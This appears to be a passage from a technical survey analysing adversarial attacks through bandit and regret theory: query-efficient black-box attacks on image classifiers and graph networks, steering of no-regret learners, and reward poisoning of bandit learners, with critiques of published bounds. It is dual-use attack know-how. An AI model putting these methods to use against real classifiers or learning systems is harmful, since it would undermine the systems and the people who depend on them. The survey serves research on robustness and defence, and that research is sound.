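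The last column averages about $(1.40, 1.08)$, which is 19 degrees away from the true gradient. When the limit applies to each value separately, the attacker uses only the signs of the estimate, and both are correct here. The first direction alone would have given the wrong sign for the second value. Moving each value by 0.01 according to the signs from that direction would still have raised the loss by 0.02, half the increase from using the correct signs.

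In high dimensions the estimate is much worse. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{q/(d+q)}$ for $d$ input values, so with 100 queries to Inception-v3 the cosine is about 0.014 and the two are nearly perpendicular. A rough estimate can still be enough to fool the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest at random, which makes about 60% of them right. One step of size 0.05 in that direction fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. A single NES estimate gets far fewer signs right, so the attack has to take many steps.

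Ilyas and colleagues argue that NES is close to the best possible method if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, because it nearly matches least squares, an optimal estimator in that case. The two methods do give nearly the same direction, because a few random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. But their theorem is too loose to prove this. With $k$ queries, it allows a difference of order $\sqrt{k/d}$ in how well the two estimates agree with the gradient. The agreement of least squares is itself only about $k/d$, so an estimate of zero would also satisfy the bound.

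### Keeping what earlier queries revealed

An attacker knows something about the gradient before estimating it. Ilyas and colleagues found that gradients at successive steps of an NES attack typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet NES starts each estimate from scratch. They also found that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, so an attacker can estimate one value for each square tile of pixels. With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, the number of unknowns falls by a factor of 36, and the same queries give an estimate about six times as well aligned with the tiled gradient.

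To use both facts, they treat gradient estimation as a bandit problem. The attacker's action in each round is a guess $v$ at the gradient, and its loss is lower the better the guess lines up with the true gradient. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Move the image a small distance in the direction of $v$, keeping the total change within the limit.
2. Draw a random direction $u$ and query the victim at two points, one displaced along $v + \zeta u$ and the other along $v - \zeta u$, where $\zeta$ is a small number.
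3. Tilt $v$ towards $u$ if the first point has the higher loss, and away from $u$ if the second does:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{L(x + \delta(v + \zeta u)) - L(x + \delta(v - \zeta u))}{\delta\zeta}\,u.$$

4. Stop if the victim's label has changed or the queries have run out.

Each round needs only two queries because $v$ carries over from the previous round. With tiling, $v$ has one entry per tile. When the limit applies to each value separately, the update treats each entry as a choice between up and down, with exponential weights like those of EXP3. The formula above follows *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The pseudocode in *Prior Convictions* reverses the two losses, which would move $v$ away from the gradient.

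In 2018 this was a large improvement. The table gives results for 10,000 images on Inception-v3 with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and at most 10,000 queries per image. The last column is calculated from the others and counts each failure as 10,000 queries:

| Method | Failures | Average queries, successes only | Average on images NES solved | Average including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
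| Bandit, carrying $v$ over | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,730 |
| Bandit, with tiles as well | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,530 |

Ilyas and colleagues prove no regret bound for this attack, and a standard one would be hard to interpret because each guess moves the image and so changes the next gradient. External regret has the same problem when the victim reacts to the attacker. A small regret would mean that the guesses lined up well with the gradient, but the victim's label might still not have changed.

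### Flipping links in a network

The attack in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* has a regret bound. A typical target is a graph neural network that sorts scientific papers into subjects using the citations that link them. The attacker controls one paper and can add or delete up to $B$ of its links. Each change has a cost, and the total cost must stay within a budget.

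The attacker chooses a list of $N$ zeros and ones, with one entry for each possible link. Finding the best list is NP-hard, so the attack lets each entry take any value between 0 and 1. In each round, the attacker adds a small random vector $\delta u$ to its current list $w$, where $u$ has length 1. It then sets the $B$ largest entries to 1 and the rest to 0, and queries the victim once with those $B$ links flipped. The query returns a loss $F$, which is lower when the victim is closer to a mistake. The attacker then adds $-\eta\,(N/\delta)\,F u$ to $w$ and brings the result back inside the allowed region.

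With 50 queries per target, the bandit attack fooled two citation classifiers on more than 80% of target papers, and in some cases more than 90%. A rival attack based on reinforcement learning reached at most 80% and needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for comparable success. On images converted to graphs, the bandit attack succeeded about 60% of the time and the rival less than 53%.

The regret bound of order $\sqrt{N}\,T^{3/4}$ is too loose to be informative for experiments of this length. For Cora, a dataset of $N = 2{,}708$ papers, the bound exceeds the number of queries, $T$, until $T$ reaches $N^2$, about 7.3 million, ignoring constants. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill leads to the best solution. The paper acknowledges that the loss is often not convex, and *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial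 Attacks* (2026) found that attacks on neural networks have many separate optima. If an attacker settles in a poor one, its regret grows linearly with $T$.

Convexity would not rescue the bound, because the proof fails when it returns from fractional links to real ones. If the victim accepted fractional links and the loss were convex, regret of order $T^{3/4}$ would follow. But the attacker has to round its list, and the proof's allowance for rounding is proportional to

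$$T N^{3/4}\sqrt{1 + \eta/\delta},$$

which grows linearly in $T$ for any positive step size $\eta$. The proof makes this term sublinear by choosing $\eta$ so that $1 + \eta/\delta = R/(N\sqrt{T})$, where $R$ is the radius of the allowed region. Since $R$ is at most $\sqrt{N}$, the right-hand side is below 1 and $\eta$ must be negative. The attacker would then be stepping in the direction that makes its attack worse.

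A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose there are two links and the attacker may flip both, but the attack works best when exactly one is flipped, with loss $|s_1 + s_2 - 1|$. This loss is convex, and the fractional list $(0.5, 0.5)$ achieves its minimum of 0. The proof assumes that the attacker flips each link at random with the probability given by its entry. This would flip both links or neither half the time, for an average loss of 0.5. The actual algorithm sets the two largest entries to 1, so it flips both links and has a loss of 1 in every round, while flipping only one would have a loss of 0.

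The published settings also give reason to doubt that the attack learns much. On Cora, $\eta N/\delta$ is about 270,000 and each entry of $u$ is around 0.02, so one update shifts a typical entry by about 5,000 times the loss, though entries must stay between 0 and 1. Unless the loss is tiny, the latest random direction determines which links the attacker flips next, and earlier queries have almost no influence. The high success rates may come more from having 50 tries than from learning which links matter.

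### Bayesian optimisation and a second network

The Gaussian-process methods in the previous section are forms of Bayesian optimisation. Shukla and colleagues keep the number of dimensions manageable by searching for a coarse pattern of 48 to 972 values, which they enlarge to the size of the image. With a limit of 200 queries, they fooled Inception-v3 on 82% of images, compared with 66% for the bandit attack with tiles and 20% for NES. The median success took six queries. The first five are random starting points, so at least half of the successes needed no more than one query chosen by the Gaussian process. With more than 1,000 queries, the bandit attack did better.

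An attacker often has full access to another network trained for the same task, and changes that fool one network often fool others. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, use such a stand-in as the starting prediction. Write $f$ for the victim's loss and $h$ for the stand-in's. Instead of assuming a mean of zero before the first query, the Gaussian process assumes $h$. After $t$ queries, its prediction is

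$$m_t(x) = h(x) + k_t(x)^{\top}(G_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y_t - h_t),$$

where $y_t$ and $h_t$ list the victim's and the stand-in's losses at the points tried so far. The queries only have to reveal where the two networks differ.

For the upper-confidence-bound rule, Cheng and colleagues prove that

$$R(T) \le \|f - h\|_k \sqrt{\frac{8\,T\gamma_T}{\log(1 + \sigma^{-2})}}.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_k$ measures the size and roughness of a function under the kernel. Without a stand-in, the bound contains $\|f\|_k$ instead of $\|f - h\|_k$, so a stand-in improves the bound only if it is close enough to the victim. The attack therefore multiplies $h$ by a weight $\lambda$, which it re-estimates from its results after each query. If $f$ and $h$ have equal norms and a correlation of 0.8 under the kernel, using $h$ at full strength lowers the bound by 37%, and the best weight lowers it by 40%. With a correlation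 of 0.4, full strength raises the bound by about 10%, while the best weight still lowers it by 8%.

The experiments follow the same pattern. After a few queries, the estimated weight was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and about 0.4 on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied. The table gives success rates within 1,000 queries and, in brackets, the average number of queries per success:

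| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, without tiles | 92.0% (214) | 45.8% (300) |
| Bayesian optimisation, no stand-in | 99.6% (83) | 89.2% (169) |
| Stand-in at full strength | 99.9% (16) | 60.8% (186) |
| Stand-in with estimated weight | 100% (15) | 91.4% (115) |

The stand-in also helped against models that describe images. With another of these models as the stand-in, the attack removed the main object from the description in 91% to 97% of cases, using 13 to 27 queries on average. Without a stand-in, it succeeded in 46% to 79% of cases.

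The regret bound doesn't explain why the attack works this quickly. The CIFAR-10 attack searches 3,072 dimensions with a Matérn kernel of smoothness $5/2$. By the lower bound in the previous section, regret in that setting is at least of order $T^{0.999}$. At that rate, average regret falls by less than 1% over 1,000 queries. The regret bound also holds only if the attacker knows $\|f - h\|_k$, which it can only estimate. The attack is fast because the two networks are similar, so an attacker without a good stand-in can't expect the same speed.

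### Queries to first success

Most papers in this area report how many queries an attack needs before it first succeeds. *GRAPE* (2026), a recent method for Bayesian optimisation in high dimensions, uses attacks as a test with the same goal of reaching a first success. An attacker that needs only one altered image can stop at the first that works, and its failed attempts only use up queries.

If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the victim always gives the same answer to the same input, the two measures agree. An attacker that repeats its first successful change from then on has regret equal to the number of failures before it. But the attacks above learn from the loss, and regret measured on such a score can be lower for an attacker that fails than for one that succeeds. Suppose a change fools the victim when its score is above 0, and the best possible score is 0.1.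 An attacker that scores −0.01 on all 50 of its queries never succeeds, but its regret is only 5.5. Another that scores −2 on 49 queries and 0.1 on the last finds an adversarial example with a regret of about 103.

A bound on cumulative regret can still guarantee eventual success. Cheng and colleagues note that the best query falls short of the optimum by at most the average regret, $R(T)/T$. In the example, an attacker whose average regret drops below 0.1 must have succeeded at least once. The second attacker shows that an attacker can also succeed without its average regret dropping that low. Cumulative regret is the better measure when every attempt counts, as it does for a jammer.

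The average number of queries to first success can also mislead, because papers usually compute it over successful attacks only. In the 2018 results, the attack that carries $v$ over averaged slightly more queries than NES (1,781 against 1,735) because it also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, it used 30% fewer. Reporting success rates at several query limits avoids this problem.

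### How the attacks compare in 2026

*Square Attack* (2019), which does not estimate gradients, soon outperformed the 2018 bandit attack. It changes a random square of pixels by the largest permitted amount and keeps the change if the attack improves. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, compared the two on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. Square Attack failed on 0.5% of images and averaged 217 queries, while the bandit attack failed on 8.4% and averaged 1,339.

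Square Attack was still a strong competitor in September 2026, when *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduced an attack called RIBA. RIBA is in effect a bandit algorithm with continuous arms, although the paper describes it as reinforcement learning, because each episode lasts one step and the state never changes. Before each new query, it fits a small network to the results so far and uses it to improve a probability distribution over changes. On CIFAR-10, RIBA needed a median of 50 queries, compared with 67 for Square Attack. On ImageNet, the result depended on the network attacked and the measure used. Against a vision transformer, RIBA had a lower median than Square Attack (79 against 102) but a higher average (311 against 204).

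The ranking changes when the attacker searches somewhere other than the pixels. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues adapted six attacks to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The attacker alters the model's internal representation of the image during the last few steps, and the victim sees the finished picture. The table gives the average accuracy that remained across eleven classifiers, which started at 89.4%. Lower figures mean a stronger attack:

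| Attack | Up to 360 queries | Up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD (gradient estimate) | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES (gradient estimate) | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter (estimates signs only) | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Bandit | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA (one coordinate at a time) | 79.6% | 70.8% |

On a compressed representation of the image, the bandit attack beats Square Attack but loses to plain NES, the method it was designed to improve on. Chen and colleagues attribute this ranking to how much of the representation each attack changes per query, with attacks that change every coordinate at once doing best. Square Attack's patches also suit pixels, because neighbouring pixels affect the target network's output in similar ways, and may suit a compressed representation less well.

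Krone and colleagues also attacked a classifier trained on adversarial examples to resist them. With up to 10,000 queries per image, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images, the same number as a standard attack with full access to the gradient. More efficient learning would probably have helped little, because few of the other images seem to have had a change of the permitted size that either attack could find. Chen and colleagues place no such limit on the change in pixels, and their strongest unguided attack cut the average accuracy of four older classifiers with similar training from 83.2% to 9.6%.

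## What can an attacker guarantee when the victim reacts to it?

The guarantees so far assume that earlier corruptions don't change how well later ones work. A victim that blocks suspicious accounts, retrains its filter or learns from its own results breaks this assumption. The relevant measures are then policy regret and Stackelberg regret. Whether the attacker can keep these low depends on how long the victim remembers and what it is trying to achieve.

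### When the first move settles everything

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no attacker can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every victim with unlimited memory. Suppose an attacker has two corruptions, and the victim permanently blocks anyone who starts with one of them but never blocks anyone who starts with the other. The victim's designer may know the attacker's algorithm, and so can choose the likelier first pick as the one that triggers the block. The attacker then starts with that corruption with probability at least 1/2 and succeeds in almost no rounds, although starting with the other would have let it succeed in every round. Its expected policy regret over $T$ rounds is at least about $T/2$, or $T/K$ with $K$ corruptions. Its external regret is practically zero, because no corruption would have worked once the victim had blocked the attacker.

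A victim can also defeat a particular algorithm without any permanent block. In another of their examples, the victim simulates EXP3 and stops each corruption with a probability equal to EXP3's current probability of using it. This pushes EXP3 towards using all $K$ corruptions equally often, so it fails in about $1/K$ of the rounds. An attacker that always used the same corruption would almost never fail, because the victim would expect EXP3 to abandon that corruption and would stop guarding against it.

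### Holding each choice for a block

The attacker can do better if the victim forgets past corruptions. A victim has memory $m$ if its response depends only on the current corruption and the $m$ before it. The victim from earlier, which was on guard for one round after a loud attack, has $m = 1$, and a filter that uses the previous 100 attempts has $m = 100$.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari's solution is to divide the attack into blocks of $\tau$ rounds and use one corruption throughout each block. The attacker runs EXP3 on the blocks as if each were a single round, with the average reward of the block as its feedback. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the victim remembers only the current corruption and responds as if the attacker had always used it. Three things then contribute to policy regret:

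- EXP3 plays $T/\tau$ blocks. If its regret over $J$ blocks is at most $R(J)$, this costs at most $\tau R(T/\tau)$, because each block lasts $\tau$ rounds.
- The first $m$ rounds of each block still reflect the previous corruption, which costs at most $m$ per block, or $mT/\tau$ in total.
- An incomplete block at the end costs at most $\tau$.

With EXP3's bound against reacting opponents, $R(J) = \sqrt{7JK \ln K}$, the total is at most

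$$\sqrt{7K \ln K}\,\sqrt{T\tau} + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer blocks increase the first term because EXP3 gets fewer chances to learn, but they reduce the second. If $m$ is fixed, the two grow at the same rate when $\tau$ is of order $T^{1/3}$. Setting $\tau = (7K \ln K)^{-1/3}\,T^{1/3}$ gives a policy regret of at most

$$(m+1)(7K \ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

apart from smaller terms.

In the earlier example, the attacker uses blocks of 47 rounds when there are a million rounds in total. A loud block then averages at most 0.21 successes per round and a quiet block at least 0.49, so the attacker can see that quiet is better. Policy regret is at most about 43,000. Always using quiet would earn 500,000 successes, so the attacker is guaranteed at least about 457,000, which is about twice as many as low external regret would allow. With 1,000 rounds, the bound is over 400 and guarantees little.

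The attacker can use this method without knowing $m$, but the bound holds only if the blocks are longer than $m$. If the attacker knows $m$, it can ignore the first $m$ rounds of each block and choose a better block length. This lowers the factor $m + 1$ to about $2m^{1/3}$, which is a drop from 101 to about 9 for a victim that remembers 100 rounds. The method also works with algorithms other than EXP3. A regret bound of order $T^{q}$ against reacting opponents becomes a policy regret bound of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$, so $T^{3/4}$ becomes $T^{4/5}$.

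### Why switching is expensive

Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether $T^{2/3}$ was the best possible rate. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, showed that it is, up to logarithmic factors. Their player loses an extra 1 each time it changes arms. This is a case of memory 1, because the extra loss depends only on the current and previous picks. An attacker would face this penalty if every change of method alerted the victim.

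In their construction, the losses of all the arms drift up and down together, and one arm is always better than the rest by a small gap $\epsilon$. A player that stays on one arm can't tell whether a low loss comes from the arm or from the drift. It can find the best arm only by switching and comparing losses before and after. Each switch provides information of order $\epsilon^2$, so finding the best arm takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ switches, which add $1/\epsilon^2$ to the player's total loss. Not finding it adds about $\epsilon T$. Both amounts equal $T^{2/3}$ when $\epsilon = T^{-1/3}$. With a million rounds, the gap is 0.01 and the player needs about 10,000 switches.

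The difficult part of the proof is designing the drift that the arms share. If it were independent noise in each round, a player could average it out while staying on one arm. An ordinary random walk would hide the gap well but would soon push the losses outside the permitted range of 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues use a walk that takes steps on many time scales. Its value in round $t$ is its value in an earlier round plus fresh noise, where the earlier round is found by changing the last 1 in the binary form of $t$ to 0. Round 180, for example, builds on round 176. Each value is then a sum of only about $\log T$ noise terms, and a player still learns little from each switch.

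A player that saw the losses of all the arms could keep its regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ even with switching costs, so the higher rate comes from bandit feedback. But the lower bound behind that rate is useful only for showing how fast regret must grow. For two arms and a million rounds, that bound is about 6, while the general lower bound of $\sqrt{KT}/20$ is about 71.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the remaining logarithmic factor. For $K$ arms and unit switching costs, the best achievable regret is of order

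$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2 + T/K)},$$

unless this exceeds $T$. Using one arm throughout each block is therefore not quite optimal. For two arms and a million rounds, the improvement is a factor of about 5.6, ignoring constants. Gan's algorithm switches at random times inside each block and gives most weight to the losses just before and after a switch, when the shared drift has had little time to move. After a high loss, it is also more likely to make a short detour to another arm. The result covers switching costs but not every victim with a short memory.

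### A victim that pursues its own payoff

A victim that learns from all its past results has unlimited memory, so the block argument doesn't apply to it. But it has its own interests, and wouldn't normally shut an attacker out forever because of a first move. If the victim runs a no-regret algorithm such as EXP3, its regret is sublinear whatever the attacker does, and the attacker can exploit this.

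Consider a game in which the attacker chooses up or down and the victim chooses left or right. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff, then the victim's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The victim earns 1 by playing Left against Up or Right against Down. The attacker earns 1 more from Up than from Down whatever the victim does, so it must play Up almost always to have low external regret. The victim then learns to play Left, and the attacker earns 1 per round. If the attacker always played Down, the victim would learn to play Right and the attacker would earn 2 per round. Always playing Up therefore has a policy regret of about 1 per round.

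This is consistent with the finding of Arora, Dinitz and colleagues that external and policy regret are compatible when both sides use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the last $m$ rounds of its history barely changes its choices, and EXP3 qualifies when $m$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. Their theorem uses a version of policy regret that switches only the attacker's last $m$ actions to the alternative and leaves the earlier history as it was. After thousands of rounds of up, a few rounds of down won't move the victim to right, so down looks worthless by this measure. The theorem doesn't rule out large gains for an attacker that plays down for longer.

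The attacker can earn more by mixing. If it chooses up with probability $p$, the victim gets $p$ from left and $1 - p$ from right. The victim prefers right as long as $p$ is below 1/2, and the attacker then earns $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$. At $p = 1/2$ the victim is indifferent. If it breaks the tie by choosing right, the attacker earns 2.5, which is the Stackelberg value.

A learning victim may not break ties that way, so the attacker should use up slightly less than half the time, with probability $1/2 - \delta$. Right is then better for the victim by $2\delta$ per round. If the victim's regret is at most $R_v$, it can choose left at most $R_v/(2\delta)$ times, and each time costs the attacker 2. Compared with 2.5 per round, the attacker loses at most

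$$\delta T + \frac{R_v}{\delta},$$

which is smallest, at $2\sqrt{R_v T}$, when $\delta = \sqrt{R_v/T}$. Against EXP3 over a million rounds, $R_v$ is at most about 1,700 and the best $\delta$ is about 0.04. The attacker earns at least 2.42 million, compared with about one million from always using up.

Deng and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows the victim's payoffs can earn at least $(V - \varepsilon)T - o(T)$ against any no-regret learner, where $V$ is the Stackelberg value, $\varepsilon$ is as small as the attacker likes and $o(T)$ is a sublinear term. The attacker doesn't have to explore or know which algorithm the victim uses. The theorem assumes that the victim has no weakly dominated option, meaning one that some mixture of its other options matches or beats against every corruption. Without this assumption, the attacker might be unable to make the response it wants strictly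 better for the victim than the alternatives.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

Whether an attacker can beat $V$ by changing its mixture over time depends on the victim's algorithm. Deng and colleagues distinguish two classes.

A mean-based learner rarely uses an option whose total payoff to date is well behind another's. Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be what option $i$ would have earned the victim over the first $t$ rounds. The learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if, whenever

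$$\sigma_{i,t} < \sigma_{j,t} - \gamma T$$

for some other option $j$, it uses $i$ with probability at most $\gamma$. It is mean-based if $\gamma$ tends to zero as $T$ grows. Common versions of EXP3 are mean-based.

A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard than ordinary no-regret. Write $r_{i,t}$ for the payoff of option $i$ in round $t$ and $i_t$ for the option the victim used. Its swap regret is

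$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{\pi(i_t),t} - r_{i_t,t} \right),$$

where $\pi$ can replace each option with a different one wherever the victim used it. If swap regret is sublinear, the victim couldn't have gained much by, for example, using middle in every round in which it used right.

Deng and colleagues' example of a mean-based learner that loses out has three options for the victim, with $s$ a small positive number:

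| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, $s$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The attacker wants the victim to respond to bottom by playing right, but if the attacker plays bottom more than half the time, the victim does better by playing middle, and the attacker loses 2 per round.

Now suppose that the attacker uses top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and bottom for the rest, that $s$ is 0.02, and that the victim always chooses the action with the highest total so far. In the first half, the victim chooses left and the attacker earns nothing. After those 500 rounds, left has a total of 10, right 0 and middle −500. Left loses its lead after ten rounds of bottom, but middle needs the entire second half to get back to 0. The victim therefore chooses right for nearly all of the second half, and the attacker earns about 980, an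 average of nearly 1 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

The victim has practically no external regret, because no single option would have earned it more overall. But playing middle whenever it played right would have earned it about 490 more, a loss that a no-swap-regret learner would have avoided. Each option such a learner plays must be close to the best response to the attacker's average behaviour in the rounds where it plays that option, so the attacker can't average more than $V$ in those rounds, apart from a vanishing amount. The same limit holds for any no-regret victim if the game is zero-sum or the victim has only two options, because with two options low external regret implies low swap regret. In the two-by-two game, the attacker can't beat 2.5 per round by more than a vanishing amount.

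Finding the best plan against a mean-based learner is hard. Deng and colleagues treat the victim's running totals as a position that the attacker steers, with the victim's response depending on which total is highest. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan, even if the attacker knows all the payoffs and the victim's exact algorithm. Their proof encodes a hard problem about networks as a game in which the attacker must spend rounds preparing each choice before profiting from it, and preparing incompatible choices reduces the profit. The number of options in these games grows with $T$, so an attacker may still be able to solve small games like the one above. They also show that the attacker needs no long-term plan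 in zero-sum games, because responding optimally to the victim's current probabilities in each round comes within the victim's regret bound of the best plan.

### When the attacker does not know the victim's payoffs

The attacker has to know the victim's payoffs to choose the right mixture. Zhang and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, no attacker can guarantee sublinear Stackelberg regret against every no-regret learner. Their payoffs differ from those in the two-by-two game, but their argument also works there.

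Suppose the attacker faces one of two victims. The matcher has the payoffs in the table, while the stubborn victim earns 1 from left and 0 from right whatever the attacker does. The stubborn victim always chooses left, so the attacker does best against it by always choosing up, which earns the attacker 1 per round. An attacker with sublinear Stackelberg regret against this victim must therefore choose down in only a vanishing share of rounds.

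The matcher can imitate the stubborn victim by always choosing left. Because the attacker sees the same responses from both victims, it almost always chooses up. The matcher has no regret because left is its best response to up. The attacker earns 1 per round instead of 2.5, so its Stackelberg regret is about $1.5T$.

A victim that always chose left would have linear regret if the attacker always used down. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a safeguard. The victim counts how much the attacker has departed from the expected behaviour and switches to a standard no-regret algorithm if the count passes a sublinear threshold. They set the threshold high enough that the attacker is unlikely to reach it, but low enough that waiting to switch adds only sublinear regret. Any test that the attacker can run against the stubborn victim without too much regret is short enough for the matcher to ignore.

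The matcher would also benefit from pretending, since it earns 1 per round this way but only about 0.5 against the attacker's best mixture. Still, the theorem allows a victim designed around the attacker's algorithm. After enough rounds of down, ordinary EXP3 would switch to right and reveal that it was pretending.

Zhang and colleagues identify several kinds of extra information that make sublinear Stackelberg regret possible again:

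- **An estimate of the victim's payoffs.** The attacker needs only enough accuracy to predict the victim's best responses. If the victim's regret is of order $f(T)$ and the estimation error is at most of order $g(T)/T$, Stackelberg regret is of order $\sqrt{T f(T)} + g(T)$. With a good enough estimate and a victim whose regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, this is $T^{3/4}$. They also prove that the $\sqrt{T f(T)}$ term is essentially unavoidable.
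- **A victim that always moves towards a better response.** If the victim has two options and shifts its probabilities in the direction that would have paid more in the last round, each shift reveals which option it prefers. The attacker can find the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of possible mixtures. In the two-by-two game, ten steps would locate it to within 0.001.
- **A known update rule.** If the attacker knows how the victim turns payoffs into new probabilities, it can use each corruption repeatedly, observe the changes and work back to the payoffs, even if they are noisy. With suitably chosen test lengths, the cost of this exploration is of order $T^{2/3}$.

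In the last two cases, the attacker sees the victim's probabilities in every round. An attacker that saw only the victim's picks would have to estimate the probabilities first.

Victims that forget quickly are also easier to learn about. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* notes that an attacker can learn to steer a victim that keeps its regret low over every long stretch of rounds. According to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), earlier work used such victims as approximate best-response oracles, which the attacker can query with one mixed strategy at a time.

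Mean-based victims are slow to react when the attacker changes its play. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, against some of these victims, the number of rounds needed to find a nearly optimal mixture grows exponentially with the number of the attacker's options. The two-by-two game suggests why. After 1,000 rounds of up, left is 1,000 points ahead, so the victim won't respond to down until it has seen about 1,000 rounds of it. If each test takes as long as all the earlier ones combined, the total number of rounds doubles with each test.

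A simulator of the victim could spare the attacker most of these rounds. Handina and colleagues show that, in a large class of games, an attacker with an accurate enough simulator needs only polynomially many interactions, including those with the simulator. They also prove that an attacker that can't check a prediction of the victim's payoffs can't, in general, guarantee both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is accurate and low regret when it is wrong. In the two-by-two game, an attacker that wrongly believes it faces the matcher would use an even mixture against the stubborn victim and earn 0.5 per round instead of 1.

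### Unknown attackers and several victims

The victim may not know what the attacker wants either. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies the problem from the learner's side. The learner knows its own payoffs, but it doesn't know which of several types of opponent it faces, only how likely each type is. It commits to an algorithm, and the opponent, which knows this algorithm, plays the sequence of moves that is best for itself.

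Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show how to efficiently construct the no-regret algorithm that is best for the learner. They describe each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run combinations of moves that an opponent can bring about. The menu of every no-regret algorithm contains everything on the menu of a no-swap-regret algorithm. The learner can add outcomes that benefit both itself and particular types of opponent, and switch to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent deviates. An informed attacker can therefore still secure nearly the Stackelberg value against such a victim, and the victim's designer can influence only what the attacker might gain beyond that. If the algorithm doesn't have to be no-regret, their method is efficient only when the game or the number of types is small.

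With several learning victims, even the Stackelberg guarantee can fail. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives a counterexample in which two learners each earn 1 when their choices match. The attacker earns 1 if both settle on one option and 0 if both settle on the other. Its Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners choose the equilibrium it prefers, but they can settle on the other one without regret and leave it with 0. In a variant, the learners cycle through three combinations of choices and the attacker averages −1/3, although its Stackelberg value is 0 even if they choose the equilibrium that is worst for it. The attacker has only one possible move in both examples, so it falls short because the standard is too high, not because it plays badly.

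D'Andrea instead uses a correlated Stackelberg value. It allows the learners' choices to depend on one another, as if they followed a common signal, and assumes the dependence that is worst for the attacker. The attacker can guarantee nearly this value per round if the learners have no internal regret, which means that no learner would have gained much by switching to a particular other option every time it chose a given one.

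### Changing moves and changing data

In all these games, the attacker influences the victim only through its own moves, and the victim sees its true payoffs. The victim's no-regret guarantee therefore applies to its actual earnings, which are at least what its best fixed option would have earned against the same moves, minus a sublinear amount. The attacker can still do harm, but the victim's regret doesn't measure it. In the two-by-two game, the victim earns about 0.5 per round against the attacker's best mixture and 1 against an attacker that always chooses up, and its regret is sublinear in both cases.

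An attacker that can falsify the victim's data has more power than one that only chooses its own actions. In the two-by-two game, the attacker does best when it plays up and the victim plays right, which gives it 3, but it can't keep the victim there because left is the victim's better response to up. If the attacker could alter the payoffs that the victim records, so that right appeared to earn 1 and left 0, a no-regret victim would learn to choose right. The attacker would then earn nearly 3 per round, above the ceiling of 2.5, while the victim would earn almost nothing. The victim's algorithm would have no regret on the false payoffs but a regret of about 1 per round on the true ones. Altering the payoffs would also carry an attack cost, which the game model doesn't include.

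## How cheaply can false rewards mislead a bandit learner?

An attacker that falsifies a bandit learner's rewards can make it pick an inferior target arm in nearly every round, while the total change to the rewards may grow only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Once every other arm looks worse than the target, a learner that is good at avoiding regret rarely picks those arms, and the attacker has to alter rewards only when it does.

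### Turning the victim's guarantee against it

Suppose the attacker leaves the target arm alone and lowers the rewards of every other arm so that each averages at least $\varepsilon$ less than the target. The victim sees only the reward of the arm it picks, so it can't tell this from an environment in which the other arms really are that bad. If it picks other arms $N$ times, its regret on the rewards it sees is at least $\varepsilon N$. If its algorithm guarantees a regret of at most $R_v(T)$ on such rewards, then on average

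$$N \le \frac{R_v(T)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest amount by which another arm's true average exceeds the target's. The attacker changes a reward by at most $\Delta + \varepsilon$ each time, so the attack cost is at most

$$(\Delta + \varepsilon)\,\frac{R_v(T)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is sublinear for any victim with sublinear regret, and a victim with a better guarantee is cheaper to attack.

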